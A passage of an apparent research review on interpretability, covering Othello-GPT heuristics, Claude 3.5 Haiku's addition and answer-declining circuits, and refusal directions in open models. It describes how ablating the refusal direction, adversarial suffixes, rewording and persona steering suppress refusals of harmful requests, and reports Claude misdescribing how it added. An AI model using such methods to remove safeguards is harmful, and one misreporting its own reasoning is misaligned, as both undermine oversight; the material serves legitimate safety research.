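The rule makes sense as a guess. A4 is at the edge of the board, and the other three squares lie in a line leading away from it. A player who has just played A4 has often captured discs along that line, and these now belong to the opponent of the player about to move. But the capture may have been along the edge or a diagonal instead. The neuron doesn't check for this, so it sometimes fires when B4 or C4 is really "mine". The note tests the rule on 50 games:

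| Board after A4 is played | Games | Neuron 421 | Effect on B4 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "yours" | 37 | Fires | Correct |
| B4 or C4 is "mine" | 7 | Fires | Wrong for at least one square |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Stays silent | None |

The neuron is therefore correct about these two squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it fires. In the other seven, the network still reached the right answer by layer 4. In one of them, a probe read C4 as "yours" after layer 2, gave no clear reading after layer 3, and read it correctly as "mine" after layer 4.

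The note also explains why neuron 421 stays inactive when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry the information that B4 has been played. Without that signal, another neuron activates and inhibits neuron 421, so the condition depends on several components.

Even when the rule is right, it is only partly responsible for the result. In the decision the note examines, it accounted for 20 to 25 percent of the change in C4 between layers 0 and 1. Two other neurons that push squares in the same line toward "yours" supplied another 30 percent of that layer's direct contribution. This fits the definition of a bag of heuristics well.

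One detailed example doesn't show that the rest of the board works the same way. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tests the idea more generally. Maar had found neurons that seemed to detect particular captures, such as one disc in a certain direction with an opposing disc at the end of the line, and he matched neurons to a long list of such rules. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activity. If the rules were a good description, the network should still have flipped the correct discs in its internal board.

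The selected neurons did no better than averaging every neuron in the layer, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons untouched. Maar considers this mild evidence against the view that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but he tested only one narrow family of rules and says his code may have a bug. That family excludes the A4 rule, which has no condition about the far end of the line. Still, the failure shows that a few convincing neurons are weak evidence that the whole layer works the same way.

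### Rules that read the board

The evidence for simple rules is stronger in the step from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if the board contains a suitable pattern. For example, a move to B4 is legal if B4 is empty, C4 is "yours" and D4 is "mine". Othello has 1,036 such patterns, with 15 to 18 for each playable square.

The 2024 team looked for neurons that detect these patterns. One neuron can respond to several patterns if they all make the same square a legal move. The team rated each neuron by its F1 score, which is 1 only if the neuron fires exactly when one of its patterns is present. On 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 percent of all patterns. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move, coverage rose to 90.6 percent. These detectors are far more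 reliable than the A4 rule, though each covers only a small part of the game.

Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percent and barely affected other moves. In layer 7, the last one, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 percent, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The team attributes this to the network having learned to give all legal moves the same probability. A move that is legal along three lines probably receives support from more neurons than one that is legal along a single line, so the network has to even out the scores.

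Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced these neurons' activity with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons in layers 5 and 6, performance dropped sharply.

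They then tested whether a neuron matters only for its own pattern. For every playable square, they removed the neurons that detect one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The square's score dropped by 1.61 on average in the first case and by 0.72 in the second. But the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only 29 percent of the positions that had the targeted pattern. The researchers concluded that the network has other ways to predict these moves.

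Some of those ways may partly bypass the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer where the network's top predictions were all legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the board was readable, and this became more common toward the end. When few squares are empty and most of them are playable, simpler cues may be enough to find legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network was using the board along with any shortcuts.

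### Is a bag of rules an algorithm run in parallel?

The 2024 team's best guess was that the network just uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. One objection is that any algorithm might look like a bag of heuristics when all its steps run at once.

A programmer could write a legal-move checker as a few nested loops. For every empty square and every direction, the program would step past the opponent's discs and check whether one of the player's own discs comes next. The processor would run many small local checks, and only their order would reflect the loops. A machine that ran all the checks at once would not have even that order. Someone who took it apart would find hundreds of separate detectors, even though a few lines of code specified them all.

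A reasonable test for an algorithm is therefore whether a short description can generate the rules. The pattern detectors do fairly well on this test, since all 1,036 patterns follow from the one-sentence definition of a legal move and the network has accurate detectors for most of them. Having many detectors is also compatible with an algorithm, because a network that checks every square at once needs separate machinery for each.

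The rules that fill in the board do worse. A correct description of captures requires a disc at the far end of the line, and the A4 rule leaves this out. There may be a short description of which guesses are useful, but nobody has found one. An exact method should also make no mistakes, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58.

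The network's limited depth could explain why it relies on guesses. Othello-GPT has only 8 layers, while a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as a game has moves. The network also can't start from the finished board of the previous move. That board is complete only around layer 5, and attention can copy it only into later layers, too late to help build the next one.

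The network must therefore build each board from earlier boards that are still incomplete. A rule that is right most of the time is useful here, as long as later layers can correct its errors. Maar found a mechanism that fits this account, in which attention heads copy the colors of squares from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves where a disc was flipped. This works roughly like a weighted vote, so an error in one earlier board need not carry over to the next. A simplified version of the mechanism agreed with the real attention output on 82 percent of occupied squares.

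Filling in a board from partial information and then checking it for patterns is a sensible procedure for a shallow network, even if many of the individual steps are unreliable. This weakens the contrast between heuristics and algorithms, though it doesn't prove that an exact method couldn't fit into 8 layers.

### A shared board and a separate switch

In Nanda's description of the network, early circuits compute the board from the moves, and late circuits use the board to predict the next move. As in the toy network, some scattered rules compute a shared value and others use it, so removing one rule has little effect, while changing a square of the board has a large one. The sum that Llama-3.1-8B stores during addition may be a similar shared value.

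However, the board holds content and doesn't select a behavior. Editing a square is like changing a number in a spreadsheet, where the formulas stay the same and produce new results. The model predicts legal moves before and after the edit, and no direction on the board makes it do anything else. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that heuristics can share an interface, but weaker evidence about whether a shared representation can act as a gate.

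A gate would need a choice between behaviors. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) introduced one by training networks of the same size on two games at once: standard Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line change color. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to infer which game it is predicting.

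The network used nearly the same board representation for both games. Directions from probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as directions from that game's own probes. A separate signal tracked which game was being played. The researchers traced it to an MLP, an attention head in the next layer, and that layer's MLP. The first MLP's output was mainly about squares whose contents would differ between the two games, so the signal partly depended on the board.

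To test the signal, Chawla and colleagues steered these three components on sequences that were legal in both games and looked at next moves that were legal in only one game. Without steering, 48 percent of the probability on these moves went to those legal in standard Othello. Steering toward standard Othello raised this share to 68 percent, and steering toward the variant cut it to 1 percent. Steering a different attention head in the same layer had no effect.

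This is closer to a gate than anything on the original network's board. Later layers must combine the signal with the board, because the moves that distinguish the games vary from position to position and a fixed push toward certain squares can't account for the result. The remaining gap is that Chawla and colleagues don't report which move-detecting neurons became active or inactive when they steered.

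They also found that the switch can be at a different layer when the games are less alike. In another variant, players delete the enclosed discs instead of flipping them, and very few long sequences are legal in both games. On those sequences, the network settled on standard Othello early and represented the variant's board poorly. Steering at layer 5, which had worked for the first pair of games, had almost no effect, so a researcher who tried only that layer might have concluded that the network had no switch. Steering at layer 2 shifted the predictions toward the variant and raised a probe's accuracy in reading the variant's board from 67 to 77 percent.

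## Claude 3.5 Haiku: parallel addition and a default of not answering

MetaOthello's switch chooses between two board games, a task far from anything a chat assistant does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how it adds two numbers and how it comes to answer or decline a factual question, so we can compare scattered rules and a possible gate within one model.

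### How the researchers traced an answer

Many neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features, similar to SAE features, in place of the MLPs.

For one prompt at a time, the researchers calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the scores of output tokens. The resulting map is called an attribution graph. The influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

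$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two. A negative value means that $s$ inhibits $t$. The researchers dropped the weakest influences and grouped features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. It also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features' activity in the original model. They found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how often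 the model uses them.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
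| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is seven away. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 because its size estimate already takes both full numbers into account. These rules are similar to those of the heuristic neurons in Llama.

The paths are also fairly independent. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't perfect, since reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

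Features like "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" act as entries in a lookup table, but they may partly be an artifact of the replacement model used to find them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn in a 2025 overview that replacement models can "shatter" geometric structure. A model that adds by rotation, like turning a dial, could therefore look like one that stores a table. The two paths fit either account, since rotation can also give the last digit.

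When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in school. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations but learned to add through a separate process. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

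The lookup features also work outside plain sums. One of them was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 59 + 36 = 95. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

In another example, the model completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted the output "9", but they also activated features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Features that represent the type of expression favored this intermediate use, which resembles the gating view.

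### Declining unless something says otherwise

The clearest candidate for a gate appears when someone asks the model about a person. Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. When they left out the chat format and had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable for a system that predicts text, since a sport usually comes next. The model acquired the habit of apologizing when Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant.

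The attribution graph suggests how this habit works. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which favor an apology. They do this for any question, so declining is the default. Features for names in general activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group further. If the name is Michael Jordan, however, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group. In simplified form, the tendency to decline is

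$$d = \max(0,\; b + u - k)$$

where $b$ is the constant push from the chat format, $u$ comes from the "unknown name" features, and $k$ comes from the "known entity" and "known answer" features. With invented numbers, Batkin might have $b = 1$, $u = 1$ and $k = 0$, so $d$ is 2. For Jordan, $u$ might be 0 and $k$ might be 2, which brings $d$ to 0.

Other parts of the model supply the fact itself. Features for Michael Jordan raise the score of "basketball", and the word "sport" in the question raises the scores of sports in general. This arrangement doesn't guarantee that $k$ is high only when the model can recall the right fact.

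The researchers tested the graph by changing the features in the original model. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the Jordan question. Most effects also required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

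On this evidence, the gate controls whether the model declines but doesn't shut off the search for an answer. On the Batkin question, the sports features were active and still pushed toward the name of a sport, but the path to the apology outweighed them. That last step looks like an output push. The gating happens one step earlier, where the "known answer" features switch off the features that favor declining. The graphs could easily have missed a shutdown of the search, though, because they hold attention fixed and models retrieve facts about a person largely through attention.

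### Hallucination as a gate opened in error

If recognizing a name and recalling a fact are separate processes, the model may start to answer a question without having the answer. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, the model answered that it couldn't name one with confidence.

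The features differed as this account predicts. On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features were active, and activating them made the model invent an answer. On the Karpathy question, several were weakly active. When the researchers inhibited them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. Without this inhibition, the model seems to have answered because it recognized the name, and to have guessed plausibly from what it had learned about Karpathy's field.

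This is one natural hallucination in one model, but other research also suggests that recognizing a subject is different from being right about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines a family of Polish models and finds that recognition and accuracy change differently as models get larger. The models' activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but even the model with 11 billion parameters almost never declines to answer, so a familiarity signal is not enough to make a model decline. Google's Gemma-4-12B does decline selectively. On the same prompts, it declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, compared with 7 of 42 well-known ones.

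*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation in Llama 3.2 3B. One signal in the model's activations indicates whether it will decline to answer, and another distinguishes correct from incorrect answers when it does answer. But in Qwen3, a single refusal direction fits the data better.

### The earlier evidence from Gemma

The idea of a familiarity signal that controls whether a model declines to answer predates the work on Claude. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for SAE features that were active on one group but not the other in all four types of entity.

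They found one such feature for each group. The feature for unknown entities was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the one for known entities on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The features came from the base model, before chat training, but they also affected the chat version. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Preventing the model from writing along that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

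Ferrando and colleagues also studied attention, which the later graphs held fixed. Certain heads in the upper layers retrieve facts by attending to the entity's name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was well known, and steering with the "known" feature increased it. This is more direct evidence for a gate than the refusals are, because it shows that the edit interfered with the retrieval of facts and didn't only make an apology more likely. However, the steering vectors that produced the refusals were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the model may have responded in ways it never does on ordinary text.

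### Does the model use these features at their normal strength?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this concern on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed the original effect on 400 questions about unknown entities, where strong steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent. Setting the "unknown" feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the entity's name raised that share by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Setting the feature at the same token to the value that strong steering reaches raised the share by 12 points. The much larger effect of the original steering therefore depended on editing the later tokens as well.

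They also matched questions about unknown entities with questions about known ones and copied each feature's natural value from one to the other. Copying the "unknown" feature transferred 12 percent of the difference in how often the model declined, and copying the "known" feature transferred 5 percent. Neither figure was clearly above zero.

In another test, Gemma answered more accurately when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation vector at the name from the common-name version to the alias version recovered nearly all of the 11-point gain in accuracy, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. So at its natural strength, this feature doesn't seem to help Gemma retrieve the facts.

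These results count against the two SAE features, but not against a familiarity signal in general. Che and Li also tested the average difference between known and unknown entities, using the same recipe that produces a refusal vector:

| Model | Difference reproduced by copying the direction's value in | Difference removed by copying the opposite value in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 percent | 7 percent |
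| Gemma 2 2B | 27 percent | 61 percent |

In Llama, setting this direction to a natural value made the model decline almost as often as it does for an unknown entity. The edit was at the entity's name, before the reply begins, so it could affect the reply only if later attention heads carried the information forward. But removing the signal changed little, probably because other components carried the same information. In Gemma, declining depended more on the direction, but the direction was far from enough to make the model decline. Neither model fits the idea that a single value determines whether it answers.

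Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, raise a different objection. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones (for example, the capital of "Norlandia"), and a simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onward. But a direction that detects invented entities was almost perpendicular to the one that produces refusals, with a cosine of 0.12 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Adding a detection direction computed from the model's activations even made the model refuse less often.

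The angle alone is consistent with the gating view, because a neuron reads one pattern and writes a different vector. A gate can therefore turn a familiarity signal along one direction into a push to decline along another. In Claude, the "known answer" and "can't answer" features are also separate and linked by inhibition. The failed steering is more informative, because if a gate read the detection direction, steering along it should have made the model refuse more. Galeone and colleagues also found two nearly perpendicular directions that both detected invented entities almost perfectly. A direction can therefore predict whether the model recognizes a name even if the model doesn't use that direction to decide whether to answer.

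The evidence for gating is strongest for groups of features, since changing the "known answer" group in Claude changes both the "can't answer" features and the reply. The evidence that any one direction accounts for the whole decision is much weaker. The mechanism may also be partly shared with refusals of harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a decision to decline that is common to both kinds of refusal, with features specific to each reason emerging sharply only in the final layers.

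## Refusal: how harm detectors feed a shared direction

The directions for declining unanswerable questions and for declining harmful requests are similar but not identical. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 between them in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, at the layer where they are most alike. The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from work on harmful requests.

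To find that direction, Arditi and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean. They used activations at the chat-format tokens between the instruction and the reply. Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate vector, so they tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that worked best. In all 13 models, adding the vector caused refusals of harmless requests, and removing the direction largely stopped refusals of harmful ones.

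The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but what it represents is less certain. The harmful instructions differed from the harmless ones both in their content and in how the models responded, so the subtraction can't separate these two differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

The direction resembles the value $g$ in the toy network, which several detectors could raise, but we learn little from these experiments about what raises it. In the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the instruction. Arditi and colleagues followed a harmful instruction with a meaningless-looking string of text, of a kind that can make the model comply. The same heads then attended to the string instead, and the activation's component along the direction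 fell to about the level of a harmless request. These heads therefore seem to carry something from the instruction to the end of the prompt.

### Tracing the direction back to its causes

In 2025, Arditi and two collaborators searched for the causes in Gemma 2 2B by working backward. They measured how far the activation at the last prompt token extends along the refusal direction at layer 15, and calculated how this number would respond to small changes at layer 5:

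$$R = h_{15} \cdot \hat{r} \qquad\qquad s_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_{h_5} R$$

$R$ measures how far the model's activation extends along the refusal direction. Its gradient, $\nabla_{h_5} R$, is the direction at layer 5 in which a small change raises $R$ fastest. The dot product of this gradient with an SAE feature $d_i$ gives the feature's score $s_i$, which is roughly how much $R$ rises per unit of the feature added. A negative score means the feature lowers $R$. The team summed the scores over all tokens in the prompt.

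One of the prompts was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which Gemma normally answers. The highest-scoring features included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination, which would make the request look harmful. The lowest-scoring features suggested a friendly reading, such as ones for social gestures and farewells. The team then added the "sexual content" feature to the prompt's activations, at about the highest strength it reaches on ordinary text. Gemma refused and gave a reason related to sexual content. In another example, the prompt asked about a lab experiment with a new bacterium, and adding the "infectious disease" feature made Gemma refuse and warn of a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

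These reasons are informative because $R$ is a single number and can't encode whether the concern is sex or disease. When the team steered with the refusal direction itself, Gemma refused in different terms. The topic must therefore reach the reply by another route, probably attention to the edited prompt tokens. This fits the gating view fairly well, but it is weaker evidence about the ordinary answer, because the team did not check whether the neurons that would have produced advice on hugging became inactive.

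The researchers handpicked the three prompts near the border between answering and refusing, where a small nudge can change the outcome. They don't expect the method to find such readable features for prompts far from the border. The examples show that a topic feature can trigger refusal, but not how often this happens.

### From many harm features to a few common ones

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. For each category, it identifies the 20 SAE features with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply begins like a refusal.

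Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. The others were specific to certain categories and tended to respond to particular words in the prompt. For example, a feature for risky behavior responded to "overdosing". The shared features were most active on the chat-format tokens at the end of the prompt, and several had labels related to caution or approval.

If the specific features feed the common ones, lowering the first group should also lower the second. When Yeo and colleagues pushed the specific features well below their normal values, the activity of the common features fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of features reduced it by only 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama, even though those sets were 100 times larger. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", also fell far more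 when they lowered the specific features than when they lowered the random ones.

Lowering the specific features while holding the common ones at their original values did little to stop refusals in Llama, which suggests that the specific features act mainly through the common ones. It had more effect in Gemma, where some harm features are also active on the final tokens and may influence the reply directly.

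This is the best evidence that many harm detectors feed a small shared group of features, but the search method made that result more likely. Yeo and colleagues considered only features whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as the refusal vector, so they would have missed a detector that writes in an unrelated direction and affects refusal through later layers. Half of the common features' activity also remained, so something else must contribute to it. Features for violence, legal terms and consequences appeared on several of the seven lists, but not all. The researchers suggest there may be intermediate steps, such as from harm to illegality to consequences, but they did not test this.

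Refusals may not all share one final stage. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found that Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests depend on different layers from its refusals to discuss its own instructions. They think this favors two separate circuits, though they tested only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, also report several refusal directions that work independently of each other.

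### Judging harm without refusing

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these mistakes to distinguish how a model assesses a request from how it responds. The paper studies Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last chat-format token before the reply.

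At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused or answered, and the same request's activations were now like those of harmless requests that the model answered. The model seems to form its decision over the few tokens in between, even though they have no content of their own.

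Taking the difference of means at the first place gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where their effects would differ. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

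The harmfulness direction passes a simple version of the test for a state write. The same edit makes the model refuse an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" to a question about harm. Both responses fit the idea that later layers use the edited value as an assessment of the request, whereas a push toward refusal words would not produce "Certainly". The test is coarse because it has only two possible answers.

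In this task, the refusal direction behaves more like a push toward certain output words. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make a bomb. Asked whether this could cause harm, the model correctly replies "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the reply to "No", which amounts to calling the bomb harmless. In an online discussion, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that the model learned to use for refusing. They added that without the two fixed options, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No".

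If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a prompt could stop a refusal without hiding the harm from the model. Yeo and colleagues found a case of this in Llama, where the common refusal features were 40 percent less active when a reworded harmful request got an answer than for a plain version, but the harm features were only 10 percent less active. In Gemma, the refusal features dropped by 73 percent and the harm features by 49 percent, so the rewording also hid much of the harm. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together to make models safer.

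The two-answer test has held up better in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated it and found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a repeat with controlled vector lengths and a random direction for comparison. The two directions may well be separate in Llama too, but the evidence that this harmfulness direction determines its judgment is weaker.

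### Which moral content matters for refusal

Harm is only one part of what models represent about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on the rest of it, using pairs of similar requests such as a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and a plan to handle those funds honestly. Patching activations from one request into the other changes the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment. The experiment then repeats the patch along only a few directions that represent moral content. The share of the effect that remains is

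$$T = \frac{\text{effect of patching only the chosen directions}}{\text{effect of patching everything}}$$

The main experiment used 42 pairs on OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. With 16 moral directions, $T$ was 66 percent for judgment but only 24 percent for refusal. Widening the set from 3 directions to 16 raised the figure for judgment but not the one for refusal, which stayed close to what a single harm direction achieved. Other models gave different results:

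| Model | $T$ for moral judgment | $T$ for refusal | $T$ for refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 66% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 85% | 59% |

OLMo's refusal signal seems to depend on harm and on information outside the moral directions. Llama's depends on a much broader range of moral content. Qwen's depends on more than the single harm direction, but with only 19 pairs the experiment couldn't establish how much more. In a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction resembles the harm direction more than it does other moral directions, but this is only a correlation.

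The OLMo result is less certain than its percentages make it seem. In a related comparison, the difference between judgment and refusal was not clearly different from zero. OLMo also refuses only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests in the test, so the experiment mostly measures movement along an internal direction rather than actual refusals.

Ai2 also publishes versions of OLMo from throughout training, so researchers can trace when these directions formed. The moral directions formed while the model was learning to predict text. Chat training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and did not change them further. Before chat training, the refusal direction had only a weak precursor, with a cosine of 0.16 to the final version. Chat training may therefore connect existing detectors to a new response. Gemma's features for known and unknown names fit this pattern, since they come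 from the base model but affect the chat model's refusals.

Models also differ in when the decision to refuse becomes fixed. In Llama, patching out harmful content consistently weakened the refusal signal at earlier layers but not at layer 16, where patching it in still strengthened the signal. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it replies, and its decision can still change during that reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. Inserting reasoning that defended a harmful request changed the outcome in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated.

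### The parts that write the refusal

The detectors, the shared direction and the words of the refusal probably depend on different layers and components. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) examined which attention and MLP blocks build the direction in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. A subset of 28 to 48 percent of the earlier blocks accounted for 88 to 101 percent of the direction's effect on behavior. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, while the MLPs made smaller ones across many layers. In Qwen3-4B, two of the MLPs contributed negatively to the direction.

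No single component dominates in OLMo either. Reblitz-Richardson found that the most important attention head supplies about 12 percent of the effect measured across heads, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 percent. MLPs write 38 percent of the total signal at the point of decision. The refusal direction is thus a sum of many contributions, much like the model's answer to an addition problem.

Other work attributes more of refusal to MLPs. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) estimates how much each component of Llama 3.1 8B contributes to refusal and finds the strongest effects in MLP outputs, mainly in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports usable refusal directions in both the attention output and the MLP output of the same model. Finding the direction in a component's output is therefore poor evidence that the component is its main source.

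These findings cover different parts of the process, so they conflict less than they seem to. Siu and colleagues stopped at the layer where the direction works best, which left out the final layers. Plausibly, early MLPs help recognize harmful content, attention carries the result to the end of the prompt, and late MLPs turn it into words. But this account combines results from several models, and nobody has traced the whole sequence in any one of them.

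The late part of the sequence is clearest in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Like many models, it refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in English.

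The model detects the harm even when it fails to refuse. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages have a cosine of about 0.9. The change that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to these directions and grows toward the last layer, where the experts push toward refusal and attention pushes against it. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little damage to its fluency. The experts most associated with harm overlap considerably between English and the other languages at layer 11, but hardly at all at the last layer. A shared harm detector may therefore feed different components in each language.

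Kompella and Mahajan also tested whether adding the harm direction directly changes the output. They added it once, at layer 10, and estimated the next token from the activations at each later layer. Refusal words became more likely at first, but the effect disappeared before the last layer. When they added the direction again for every token the model generated, it refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 percent of the harmful cases. If the direction simply made refusal words more likely, the effect would have lasted through the final layer in the first test, so it must build up as the model writes. Sarvam-30B reasons in text before answering, so a small change in its assessment has time to affect the reply.

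In Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, late experts similarly write the refusal and attention opposes it. Strengthening these experts raised refusals only to 59 percent before the text broke down. Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether refusal also builds up during generation in this model.

### Persona as another control on refusal

A model may detect harm and compute a refusal signal but still not refuse. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied the character a model adopts in a conversation. They compared activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions, and used the difference as a persona direction. On 313 harmful prompts, steering toward compliance lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 97 to 2 percent. But in 56 percent of cases the output was neither a refusal nor a usable answer,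 so the steering did more than remove an obstacle to answering. In Qwen2.5 7B, the refusal rate fell from 69 to 32 percent.

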